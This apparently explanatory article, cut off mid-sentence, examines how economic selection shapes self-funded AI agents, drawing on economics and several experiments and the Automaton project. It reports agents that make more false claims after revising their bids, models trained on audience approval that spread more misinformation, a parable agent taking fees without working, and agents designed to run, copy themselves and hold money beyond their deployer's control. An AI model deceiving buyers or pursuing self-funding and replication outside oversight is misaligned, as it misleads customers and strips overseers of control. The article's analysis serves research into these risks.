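# Economic selection on AI agents that hold their own funds

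## How software can hold money, and what economic selection means

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions over many steps, such as browsing the web, writing and running code, or ordering services from other software. Each call to the model costs money, as do the server and the outside tools. The deployer, the person or company that set the agent running, usually pays these costs. Since about 2024, some deployers have instead given the agent control of a sum of money to pay its own running costs, so that it stops when the money is gone. Some of these self-funded agents try to earn money by trading or selling work. Others depend on gifts, or on money from people who buy a crypto token linked to the agent.

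When many such agents run at once, and those with more money last longer or leave more copies, the mix of agents changes without anyone planning the result. Economists have argued since 1950 over whether competition among firms works the same way. Their dispute is a good guide to what a population of self-funded agents might become, though they assume that competitors have money to lose, which is unusual for software.

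### Keys and wallets

A bank has to know which person or company its customer is, so it will not open an account for a program. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and it does not require users to identify themselves. Each balance is held at an address that software computes from a private key, which is a very long random number. To spend the balance, the holder of the key uses it to put a digital signature on a payment instruction. The computers record the transfer if the signature matches the address and the balance is large enough. A crypto wallet is essentially software that stores private keys and signs with them, and a program can do both without help.

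Most agents' bills are in dollars, while the price of a coin like bitcoin or ether can move by several percent in a day. Agents can limit this risk by holding stablecoins, which are tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and hold reserves for that purpose. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper on agents that pay their own costs, lists services that already take crypto payments for model calls, and payment protocols such as x402 that let a program pay without a person approving each purchase. The issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze the balance at a given address, so the paper's claim that nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the protocol level is too strong for stablecoins.

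If the key is stored in an ordinary file on a server, whoever runs the server can read it and take the money. A trusted execution environment reduces this risk. It is a section of a processor that encrypts its own memory and keeps the operating system and the machine's operator from reading it. The agent's program generates its key inside this environment and never writes it outside. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the code it has loaded, so that an outsider can check which program holds the key, a process called remote attestation. However, the operator can still switch the machine off, and the programmer may have included a way to withdraw the money. Researchers with physical access to the chips have also extracted secrets from such environments.

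### Control without ownership

Holding a private key lets someone move money but doesn't make them its owner. A thief who copies a key controls the coins without owning them, and an employee with a company card can spend money that belongs to the company. A program that holds a key has the same kind of control. Qu and colleagues note that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor and look instead to developers, deployers and operators when something goes wrong. They cite a 2025 case in Florida in which a federal judge let a product liability suit proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide.

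The money in an agent's wallet normally belongs to someone else, most often the deployer who put it there. This usually makes little difference, because the deployer keeps a copy of the key or can change the program. Once the deployer has given up both the key and the ability to change the program, the owner can no longer spend the money, though the program still can without owning any of it. Who legally owns the agent's later earnings is unsettled.

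### Self-sovereign agents and the break-even condition

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human involvement. Such an agent has four properties: it works without real-time oversight, obtains and spends its own resources, persists beyond any one machine, and adapts its behaviour to changing conditions. Few if any existing systems have all four, so the paper sorts agents into four levels.

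At Level 1, an agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment. The sponsor can easily end it by stopping the process or revoking its credentials. Level 2 begins when the agent can hold and spend funds on its own, buy the model calls, storage and computing it needs, and expects to earn at least what it spends. Such an agent still depends on a particular host or on an account in a person's name, and shutting down that instance stops it however much money it has. Levels 3 and 4 add copying to other machines and revision of the agent's own code.

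The threshold for Level 2 is the break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue over some period, such as a day, and the right-hand side is the running cost over the same period. The first amount below assumes that the agent works 24 hours a day at about one dollar an hour, the running cost that the Chinese developer MiniMax reports for its M2.5 model and that Qu and colleagues cite. The other amounts are invented.

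| Term | What it pays for | Dollars per day |
|---|---|---|
| C_inf | calls to the language model | 24.00 |
| C_tool | outside tools and data services | 3.00 |
| C_cloud | server and storage | 2.00 |
| C_tx | blockchain transaction fees | 0.50 |
| C_retry | work wasted on failures and repeats | 2.50 |
| Total | | 32.00 |

Suppose the agent does one job a day for $40, and the client pays only if the work is acceptable. If clients accept 80 percent of the jobs, expected revenue is $32 a day and the agent breaks even. At 70 percent it loses an average of $4 a day, and a starting balance of $50 would last twelve and a half days at that rate. At 90 percent it gains an average of $4 a day.

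An agent that breaks even on average can still go bankrupt. This one loses $32 on each rejected job, so two rejections in the first three days empty its wallet. Even with 90 percent acceptance, about 9 in 100 such agents eventually go bankrupt, and an agent that exactly breaks even is certain to go bankrupt if it runs long enough. Survival therefore depends a good deal on the size of the first deposit, which comes from the deployer and has nothing to do with how well the agent works.

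Qu and colleagues found little evidence that real agents meet the condition over long periods. They pointed to the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects. Even leading agents finished only about 2.5 percent of its work to a professional standard, though that figure predates several generations of models. Their other criticism is less dated. Benchmarks generally count completed tasks, and hardly any compare the revenue from a task with the cost of doing it.

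An agent can also pay its bills for months without breaking even, using its first deposit or other people's money. Qu and colleagues use "self-funded" only for agents that earn enough to cover their costs. In the wider sense, the term means any agent that pays its running costs from money it controls, including agents funded by donors and token buyers.

### Who keeps the surplus

Once an agent has copies, someone must decide whose money each copy spends. The paper describes three arrangements, which leave the deployer with very different powers.

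With independent wallets, each copy holds its own key and keeps everything it earns. The deployer gets no income and has no financial control over the copies.

With a shared wallet, all copies pay into and draw on one fund that the deployer set up. The deployer profits from the whole group and can stop it or keep it from growing by withdrawing the money. A copy that loses money keeps running at the others' expense, so bankruptcy no longer separates good copies from bad ones and can only end the whole group. The paper does not discuss this side effect.

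The third arrangement is a kind of tax. Each copy has a private wallet for its own costs and a second one that it shares with the deployer. When the private balance passes a threshold, the copy moves a fraction of the excess into the shared wallet. With a threshold of $100 and a rate of one half, a copy holding $140 would transfer $20. The deployer has an income but cannot leave a copy without funds by emptying the shared wallet. Qu and colleagues expect shared and taxed wallets to appear first because the people who build agents earn money from them.

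### Selection without biology

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of what natural selection requires in *The Units of Selection* (1970). A population evolves by natural selection while three conditions hold: its members differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that do so too. In a later passage, quoted in the philosophy of biology chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin restated the third condition in terms of traits, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and called the three conditions together necessary and sufficient.

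Lewontin stressed that inheritance could be cultural rather than genetic, and that members of a population need not compete for something scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster. Agents that never bid for the same job could be under selection in the same way.

The fitness signal is the quantity that determines which agents survive or get copied. It might be an agent's wallet balance, its profit over some period or the price of a token. If some agents go bankrupt and nobody copies the rest, the market filters the existing agents once and adds no new ones. Change builds up over generations only if copying, by whatever means, depends on the fitness signal.

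### Firms that survive without maximising

Economists took up the idea because textbook theory assumed that firms maximise profit, but managers cannot know in advance which action will do that, since each action has a range of possible outcomes. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) proposed an explanation that does not depend on managers' reasoning. Firms that make a positive profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever anyone intended. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not make the largest possible profit.

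Alchian's example is a crowd of travellers who leave Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so eventually the only people still driving are on that road. An observer might praise their foresight, though they had none. If the petrol stations were moved to another road, the pattern of travel would change even though no driver had changed course. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the pattern without knowing anything about the drivers. Alchian likewise argued that higher wages would shift an industry towards firms that use less labour, even if no manager ever adjusted his workforce.

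Alchian himself concluded from this argument that survival is weak evidence of merit. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's hundred-year history therefore proves nothing about its skill unless we know how many firms started with it and what risks they took. The same is true of agents over much shorter periods. About half of the hypothetical agents above that lose $4 a day on average would still be running after ten days.

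Milton Friedman went further than Alchian in a 1953 essay, which *Optimisation and Evolution* (Hodgson, 1994) calls an often-quoted defence of the maximisation hypothesis. Friedman argued that even if habit or chance governs what a business does, it will prosper and be able to expand if its behaviour happens to match what a well-informed maximiser would do. Otherwise it will lose resources and survive only if more come in from outside. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised expected returns. Alchian thought positive profit was enough for a firm to survive, and doubted that trial and error would lead any single firm to the best course. Friedman's exception for outside resources matters more for agents than for the firms he had in mind, because an agent with generous donors can ignore its customers.

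### Objections, and what firms inherit

Edith Penrose, an economist who became known for her theory of how firms grow, attacked the biological analogy in 1952. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she argued that the analogy leaves out people's aims and decisions, which explain business conduct. Describing an innovation as a chance mutation therefore leaves it unexplained. She also disliked how talk of natural laws makes outcomes that people chose and could regulate seem inevitable. Late in life she became friendlier to evolutionary economics.

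Her first point shows that selection is seldom the whole explanation. I don't think it shows that selection fails to happen, because Lewontin's conditions don't depend on where variation comes from.

 When a deployer rewrites an agent's instructions after a bad week, the market supplied the bad week and the deployer supplied the change.

Sidney Winter (1964) objected in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* that Alchian had not explained heredity, meaning how successful behaviour lasts and spreads. A firm that hits on the right price by accident this year may miss it next year, and a rival that wants to imitate the firm has no method to copy. Poor performers also persist where competition is weak. Hodgson recounts that Winter therefore tried to work out when selection would favour maximisers at all. Friedman's conclusion depends on those conditions holding.

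Winter later gave his own answer with Richard Nelson. In *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) argue that a firm's routines are what lasts, meaning its settled ways of setting prices, hiring, making things and looking for improvements. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) credit the book with applying variation, replication and selection to firms. Routines are only roughly like genes. Much of a routine is unwritten know-how, so a rival, or even a new branch of the same firm, copies it imperfectly. Routines also change through both learning and selection, and in *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics*, Nelson and Winter (2002) build this into their account of how firms behave.

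### What plays the part of a routine in an agent

Philosophers of biology separate the thing that gets copied, the replicator, from the interactor, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes as the entity that meets the environment as a whole and on which selection acts directly. In a population of self-funded agents the interactor is the running agent with its balance. Four things could be the replicator:

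- the prompt, which is the standing text that tells the model what to do;
- the code around the model, including its tools and any fixed rules for trading or spending;
- the memory, meaning files in which the agent stores what has happened and what worked;
- the model itself.

The first three are files, which a computer can copy exactly and almost for free, so heredity can be far more faithful among agents than among firms. But most agents rent their model from a company that serves the same one to thousands of others, so the model varies little between competitors and changes when the provider releases a new version. A model can also give different answers to the same question, and a profit that came from one lucky answer leaves nothing in the files for a copy to inherit, which is Winter's objection again. Finally, a copy that receives a large deposit from a rich agent will last a long time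 even if its prompt is poor.

An agent can pass its memory to a copy, a kind of inheritance that genes do not allow. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tells an invented story about an agent that keeps going in circles while fixing bugs. It gives its copy a note that says to log every attempted fix, and the copy solves its first bug at half the cost. This variation is deliberate, as Penrose would have insisted, and also heritable. Another agent in the story takes a fifth of the fee in advance and never does the work, and it has dozens of copies by the time the platforms notice. The essay presents the story as a parable, not a forecast, so it is not evidence of what agents do.

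Any fitness signal separates traits that affect it from traits that don't. When the signal is an agent's balance, priced traits are behaviours that change what the agent receives or has to pay, and unpriced traits are those that leave the balance unchanged. Selection on the balance favours profitable traits, whether honest or not. It doesn't act directly on unpriced traits, but one may still spread because it is in the same prompt as a profitable trait. The advance-fee trick was profitable until the platforms reacted. If they had charged the agent for the clients' losses from the start, selection would have worked against the trick.

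### Limited liability

Limited liability means that when a company cannot pay its debts, its owners lose at most what they put in. If someone puts $1,000 into a company and it does $50,000 of damage, the company pays out its $1,000 and fails, and the injured people go without the other $49,000 unless there is insurance or a court makes an exception and reaches the owner. The rule protects the owners of registered entities, and a program with a wallet is not one, although some lawyers have proposed putting a company around it. A deployer who gives an agent $50 has limited what the agent can spend, but not what a court may order the deployer to pay. Whatever the deployer owes, the wallet itself cannot go below zero. An agent with $50 stops whether it owes $60 or $60,000, and the fitness signal records the same failure for both debts.

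## A simulated market where agents go bankrupt

Researchers can study selection on agents' account balances without real money by keeping the accounts in software. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated small populations of agents that sold answers to arithmetic problems. Bankrupt agents disappeared, and altered copies of the more profitable ones replaced them. The researchers designed the experiment to meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. They told the agents nothing about money, so the results cannot come from any agent's plans.

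### How the market worked

Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, and differed only in their prompts. In each round they received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submitted a number. They had no calculator and no memory of earlier rounds, and they never learned whether an answer was right.

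Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it also paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, it paid no fines for errors but paid 1 unit for every token it wrote. Tokens here are the words and parts of words that a model produces, not crypto tokens.

When a balance fell below zero, the program removed the agent. It then picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent started with this prompt and 1,000 units.

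Rewriting alone might push prompts in some direction, regardless of what the market rewards. To measure this, the researchers added a neutral control without money, in which the program replaced two random agents per round with rewrites of other random agents. They ran each of the three conditions ten times.

### The arithmetic of survival

In the accuracy market, an agent that answers correctly with probability a gains an average of 100 − 500(1 − a) units per round, so it breaks even at 80 percent accuracy. In the token market, an agent that writes t tokens gains 100 − t units, so it breaks even at 100 tokens.

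The first agents were far from both. The average agent was 37 percent accurate and lost 215 units a round in the accuracy market. In the token market, it used 309 tokens and lost 209 units a round. At those rates, a balance of 1,000 units falls below zero in round 5 in either market. Luck mattered more in the accuracy market, where three wrong answers in a row bankrupted a new agent and three right ones left it 300 units richer.

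| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, round 1 to round 25 | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founders (of 20) with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents from the most successful founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

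By the last round, the average agent in the accuracy market was gaining 70 units a round. The average agent in the token market was still losing 60, which would use up a new deposit in 17 rounds. Some agents there may have made a profit by writing fewer than 100 tokens, but the population as a whole was losing about 1,200 units a round and kept going only because each replacement brought in another 1,000. Alchian's firms needed a positive profit to survive, whereas these agents could last longer and become parents just by losing money more slowly than their neighbours.

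### How much of the change was selection

Accuracy rose in the neutral control too. With only ten runs, chance could explain that rise. But token use also went up, and Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that the rewriting model tends to make prompts more elaborate. The better measure of selection is therefore the gap between each market and the control in the last round. Accuracy was 27 points above the control in the accuracy market and 57 points below it in the token market. Both gaps are statistically significant, as is the gap in token use between the token market and the control. The accuracy market used 60 more tokens than the control, but that difference could be chance.

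The family trees also show selection. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from a single founder. The neutral control replaced agents just as fast but kept five times as many founding lines, so turnover alone does not explain the loss of the other lines.

Late prompts in the accuracy market had lines such as "Double-check your calculations", while the token market produced "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Nobody had asked for either style. The rewriting model produced many kinds of prompts, and the market determined which lasted.

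### Why accuracy fell when errors were free

The token market did not reward accuracy, so selection did not act on it directly. Accuracy fell because prompts that discouraged the model from writing out its steps saved money on tokens, and without those steps the model could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers.

Biologists call this a correlated response to selection. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold, in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983), described it with the equation

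Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ lists the change in the average of each trait over one generation. The selection gradient β lists how strongly each trait affects fitness while the other traits stay the same. G is a table of inherited variation. It contains the variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two traits vary together. With t for token use and a for accuracy, the equation becomes

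Δt̄ = G_tt β_t + G_ta β_a

Δā = G_ta β_t + G_aa β_a

In the token market, β_a is zero because a wrong answer costs nothing, and β_t is negative because tokens cost money. The second line then reduces to Δā = G_ta β_t. Agents that write more also tend to be more accurate, so G_ta is positive. Multiplying it by the negative β_t makes Δā negative, so accuracy falls.

Suppose G_tt is 10,000, G_ta is 18 and β_t is −0.001. One generation then lowers token use by 10 and accuracy by 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Stronger selection would speed up both changes but leave their ratio the same. These values are invented, but the ratio matches the experiment, where accuracy fell by 27 points while token use fell by 149.

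Pilgrim and colleagues measured the correlation between accuracy and token use but did not estimate G. The correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and nearly the same in each condition, which suggests that the link comes from the model and not from the market. However, this correlation is in the agents' behaviour, while G includes only what offspring inherit. The equation also leaves out any bias in the rewriting, and G can change as the population does.

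Rewriting a prompt can separate two unrelated instructions by deleting one of them, but accuracy is much harder to separate from token use when the model does arithmetic by writing out the steps. Giving the model a calculator would probably have weakened this link, and the same charge per token might then have done little harm. Whoever sets the prices needs to know which traits are linked in a given model with given tools, and may find out only after setting them.

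### What the experiment leaves out

Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as showing that one set of conditions is enough for agents to evolve. They used one model and one kind of task, and chose some of the settings after a pilot. Because the agents never traded or communicated, the researchers compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. The program did all the copying, but in a real market deployers might do it by dropping prompts that lose money and reusing those that earn it.

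No condition combined the fine with the charge for tokens. At these rates, the combination would have bankrupted every agent, since an agent that was 94 percent accurate and used 443 tokens per answer would lose 373 units a round. A realistic test would need a higher price per answer or cheaper tokens.

The token market was also unusual in that its customer kept paying full price even when nine in ten answers were wrong. The researchers concede that agents that do poor work are less likely to succeed where someone verifies it, but point out that in some fields nobody can or does.

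### Paying for persuasion

The agents in the token market did bad work without trying to mislead anyone. But when the reward depends on persuading a buyer, an agent can profit directly from a false claim.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. A client chose between two bidders based only on their public statements, and an auditor later compared those statements with the profiles. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played both client and auditor. After a session, the bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

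The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions contained nothing about deception, the models won between 2 and 10 percent of contracts before the rewrite and between 20 and 48 percent after it. The share of turns with a false claim rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, for example from 64 to 78 percent for GPT-5.

The experiment by Ying and colleagues can't establish their claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rival strategy can displace once it is common. Each agent revised its instructions only once, and the experiment didn't copy winners into a larger population. Deception was also present before any revisions, when the auditor found at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 percent of sessions.

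The experiment also provides little evidence of how a truthful bidder would do. In one version, the agents reviewed their bids with truthfulness as the goal, and Gemini won every contract. But in that version Gemini and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 without that goal. The experiment ends when the client picks a winner, so no agent has to deliver the work or deal with a bad reputation.

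El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed the models themselves. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

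The trained models generally beat the originals, and harmful behaviour also increased in nine of ten combinations of model and behaviour. With the second method, Qwen's share of social media posts with false information rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, while it won 57.5 percent of contests against its untrained version. The exception was Llama, whose false posts became rarer. Misrepresentation in sales pitches increased only slightly in absolute terms. After the same training, Llama's pitches won 55.9 percent of contests, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent relative rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods.

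Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons. This supports the claim that the models became more persuasive, though it doesn't test whether falsehoods were the reason. When El and Zou repeated the simulations with an audience described by age, income and similar facts, populist language and misrepresentation rose again. But false information in election statements did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly, so the harm depends on what the audience likes.

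### Markets built to improve joint work

Computer scientists have also used bankruptcy and copying to make groups of programs solve problems together. Eric Baum named his first system the Hayek Machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices coordinate knowledge that no single person has. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996), simple agents bought and sold the right to act on a version of Blocks World, a puzzle in which a program must copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time.

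*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version in which the agents hold an auction before each step. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, makes its move, keeps any resulting reward, and then receives the next winner's bid. An agent that becomes rich enough creates a mutated copy, gives it starting capital, and takes a share of its profits. An agent whose wealth falls below its own starting capital disappears.

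Suppose agent A buys the first turn for 10, B buys the next from A for 30, and C buys the last from B for 60. C solves the puzzle and receives 80. A and C each make 20 and B makes 30, although only C received money from outside the market. If B had left the blocks in a mess, a sensible C would have bid less, and B would have borne the loss. An agent that pays too much for a hopeless position goes bankrupt.

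This works under conditions that people mostly take for granted in ordinary markets. Everything of value has an owner, so no agent can spoil the puzzle or claim a reward without buying the position first. Trades are voluntary, and money is conserved, meaning that whatever one agent pays, another receives. If agents also trade only when they expect a profit, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the whole group gets from outside.

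Starting from random programs, the economy learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks of 200 blocks, while competing methods reached at most 8. Baum and Durdanovic then tested what happened when they broke their own rules. When agents had a way to create money, the system learned to exploit it and stopped solving the hard problems. When a tax removed money too quickly, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. In another variant, a lottery weighted by the bids chose the winner, so an owner could no longer keep its position by outbidding everyone else. This variant never solved problems with more than six blocks.

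*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied the same payment chain to language models. The agents share one model and differ in their prompts, which tell each agent when to bid and what to do if it wins. Each agent has a fixed bid and pays a periodic rent. The system creates new agents by rewriting the prompts of rich ones, and tries to correct the prompts of bankrupt agents before returning those agents to the market. A newcomer bids slightly more than its rivals, so it gets at least one chance to act.

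On MATH, a set of competition problems, a group of agents with narrow roles and short answers went from 15.9 percent correct to 57.0 in its best run. The group averaged 43.9 percent over runs, while a single agent with the same model and no such restrictions scored 51.9. On a set of financial research questions, the group averaged 52.5 percent, against 45 for a single agent.

Removing the auction lowered the financial score only to 48.0. The score fell to 33.5 when the system stopped copying rich agents, and to 26.0 when it stopped correcting bankrupt ones. Most of the gain on that task therefore came from replacing agents rather than from the auction. The market that drove accuracy down to 10 percent also replaced agents.

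### Which payment rules made the difference

Selection improved the work when outside money depended on a checked result. The accuracy market fined every wrong answer, Baum's puzzles paid only for the right stack, and Qi and colleagues rewarded success on the task. By contrast, agents in the token market earned the full fee for any number. The bidding arena and the simulated audiences rewarded convincing messages, and an agent lost nothing by making a false claim unless the buyer recognized it as false.

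Conservation of money matters in fewer cases. Accuracy rose in the accuracy market even though the market kept giving out new deposits. In the token market, short wrong answers would have been the cheapest way to earn the fee even if all the money had come from customers. Conservation matters when agents pay one another, because without it they can survive on money they create among themselves. It still does not rule out collusion, since Qi and colleagues show that a cartel can survive as long as the group's total income from outside covers its costs.

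The evidence for this division is only suggestive, because the experiments differ in their models, tasks and methods of change. A few comparisons vary the payments within one design, such as the token market versus the accuracy market, and Baum's broken rules. Qi and colleagues also changed the size of the rent or the rewards on MATH, which lowered the average score from 43.9 percent to between 39.0 and 41.8 percent. However, the rewards still depended on success. A more direct test would repeat the bidding arena with a client who discovers false claims after delivery and takes the money back.

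Sums and stacks of blocks are also easy to check, unlike much of the work that agents sell. If the customer in the accuracy market had caught only half of the errors, an agent would have broken even at 60 percent accuracy instead of 80, and if the customer had caught one in five, at zero percent.

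## Agents that must pay their own running costs: Automaton and OpenLife

Pilgrim and colleagues never told their agents that they had a balance. In 2026, by contrast, the designers of two live projects gave agents real money, told them how much was left, and warned them that they would stop when the money ran out. Automaton is open-source software that anyone can run, and its developer has disclosed little about what its agents earn. OpenLife is a study of six agents by researchers in Japan, who report that none could support itself.

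### How an Automaton works

Sigil Wen, a software developer, announced Automaton on 17 February 2026 as the start of "Web 4.0", an internet whose users are AI agents instead of people. The project's public code repository, Conway Research's *Automaton*, includes documentation describing an agent that runs continuously, can edit its own code and copy itself, and needs no human operator.

To start one, a person called the creator enters a name and a "genesis prompt" containing the agent's instructions. The software generates an Ethereum wallet, which the agent uses to sign in to Conway Cloud, a service that sells servers and model calls for stablecoins. On each turn, the software gives the language model the agent's balance, its history and a description of its identity. The model then chooses an action, such as running a command, buying a domain name or sending a payment, and receives the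 result.

Model calls cost money, so the agent sleeps between bouts of work. While it sleeps, a small scheduled program called the heartbeat checks the balance and the state of the server. The heartbeat idea comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that wakes an agent at fixed intervals to look for something to do. Christopher (2026) explains in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that every wake-up uses paid model calls, and that an agent left running overnight can produce a large bill.

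An Automaton's balance also determines how it runs:

| Tier | What changes |
|---|---|
| Normal | The agent uses a leading model and wakes often |
| Low compute | It switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | It makes as few model calls as possible and looks for "any path to revenue" |
| Dead | The balance is zero and the agent stops |

The two middle tiers give an agent more time before its money runs out, but they also make its ability depend on its wealth. After a bad week, the agent has to use a weaker model. If that model reduces revenue by more than it saves in fees, a temporary loss becomes permanent.

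An Automaton that does well can start a child by funding a wallet for it and writing its genesis prompt. The software records who descends from whom. Each child keeps its own earnings, as in the independent-wallet arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe. In its documentation, Conway Research expects selection to decide which family lines last. Unlike in the simulated market, where a program picked the parents by their profit, each parent decides whether to spend money on a child. A tendency to copy early would therefore be heritable, and it could spread even among agents that are poor at earning.

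The creator can add money at any time with a single command. An Automaton whose creator keeps funding it could therefore run for years without a customer. This is the exception Friedman made for firms that receive outside resources.

### Payments without an account

HTTP, the standard that browsers and websites use to exchange pages, has included a code for "payment required", numbered 402, since the 1990s, but few sites ever used it. x402, a payment standard that the crypto exchange Coinbase helped to develop, uses this code. When an agent requests a data file, for example, the server replies with code 402, a price and a payment address. The agent repeats the request with a signed stablecoin payment attached, and the server checks the payment before delivering the file.

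Neither side needs an account with the other, and no person has to type in a card number. According to Christopher, the internet company Cloudflare already supported x402 for tools and content, and Conway Cloud claims to add computing that an agent can buy the same way, with no identity check. Hosting companies usually rely on knowing a customer's name so that they can bill the customer if its program damages other machines. A seller that knows only a wallet address can recover no more than the wallet contains.

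### Three laws and one number

Every Automaton has a constitution of three ranked laws. The first forbids it to harm people, deceive or steal from them, or break into other systems, and overrides everything else, including the agent's survival. The second requires it to earn its living through honest work that others pay for voluntarily, and forbids spam and scams. The third requires it to be open about what it is and gives its creator the right to audit it, but lets it keep its strategy secret from strangers and refuse their instructions. The software stops an agent from editing this file and copies it to every child agent.

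Protecting the file prevents changes to its wording but can't make a model follow it. Conway Research calls honest work the only path to survival, but the software uses only an agent's balance to determine whether it keeps running, and fraud can also raise that balance.

Selection can't remove a law that every child inherits word for word. But genesis prompts vary, and some will lead the model to interpret "honest work" more loosely than others. If the looser interpretation earns more, those prompts will spread even though the constitution stays the same. The model's training might limit this, since its provider has also trained it not to deceive people, but Conway Research has not reported how often the agents follow the laws when money is short. The creator can also remove the laws before starting an agent, because the licence lets anyone change the code.

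### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Wen's announcement two days later. He objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" in a post that ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reproduces. He thought that for now this leads to agents that produce worthless content instead of solving people's problems. Later, when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, it would raise the risk of an irreversible bad outcome. He also complained that the project relies on the infrastructure of large technology companies, according to CryptoRank's *'This is wrong,' Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. Conway Cloud resells models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so an agent with plenty of money could still lose access to the model it depends on.

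A deployer who pays an agent's bills each month has a reason to check what it is doing, and can stop paying. A self-funded agent can keep running after its deployer has lost interest. If its customers are people, it still gets some feedback from them, so Buterin's worry applies most to agents funded by trading profits, sales to other agents, or work that nobody checks, as in the token market.

Nader Dabit, a software developer, answered that crypto has always advanced through experiments. In Christopher's summary, most of the people who moved the field forward built something strange before anyone saw the point. This reasonably answers the complaint about worthless content, since early versions of useful things are often bad. It doesn't address the second half of the objection, because an experiment with an irreversible result can't be repeated. Christopher wants more such experiments, but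 in controlled settings.

Wen's defence is that AI autonomy will come anyway and is safer to develop in public, where people can watch. Anyone can read Automaton's code. But TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, reports that he would not say which ways of making money were working, saying that successful agents, like human traders, keep their methods to themselves. Critics would need to know those methods to judge whether the agents are honest.

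### What Automatons have earned

The repository, Wen's interview and Christopher's article give no reliable figure for the earnings of any Automaton. Wen said in the interview that thousands of agents were running and checking the code repository for new versions. He mentioned that they looked for income in prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from selling software subscriptions. He expected most agents to fail and a few to do very well, as with start-ups.

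The only payments he described in detail were his own purchases of server credits, which he bought $1,000 at a time and the agents used up within minutes. He had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. TBPN Digest gives no figure for what the agents paid in return, so he may have been reselling the credits to them or subsidizing them himself. The heavy demand for servers shows that many people had started agents, but not whether those agents were making a profit or spending down their deposits. Christopher noted the same week that nobody had yet verified that Conway Cloud could operate at a meaningful scale.

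Blockchain records could settle some of this, since anyone can read the payments into and out of a wallet. However, a customer's payment and a top-up from the creator look the same unless the reader knows who controls the sending address. An audit would therefore need the creators' addresses as well as the agents'.

### How much the first deposit matters

Even if some Automatons earned slightly more than they spent, their survival would still depend on the first deposit, and a standard result about random sums shows how much.

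Let μ be the agent's average surplus per day, σ the standard deviation of that surplus, which measures how far a typical day is from the average, and W the starting balance. If μ is zero or negative, the agent is certain to run out eventually. If μ is positive, write p(W) for the chance that it ever does. An agent that loses $200 must first lose $100 and then lose another $100, and if its balance moves in small steps, each of these losses has the same probability. So p(200) is p(100) squared. The only functions that behave like this for every amount have the form

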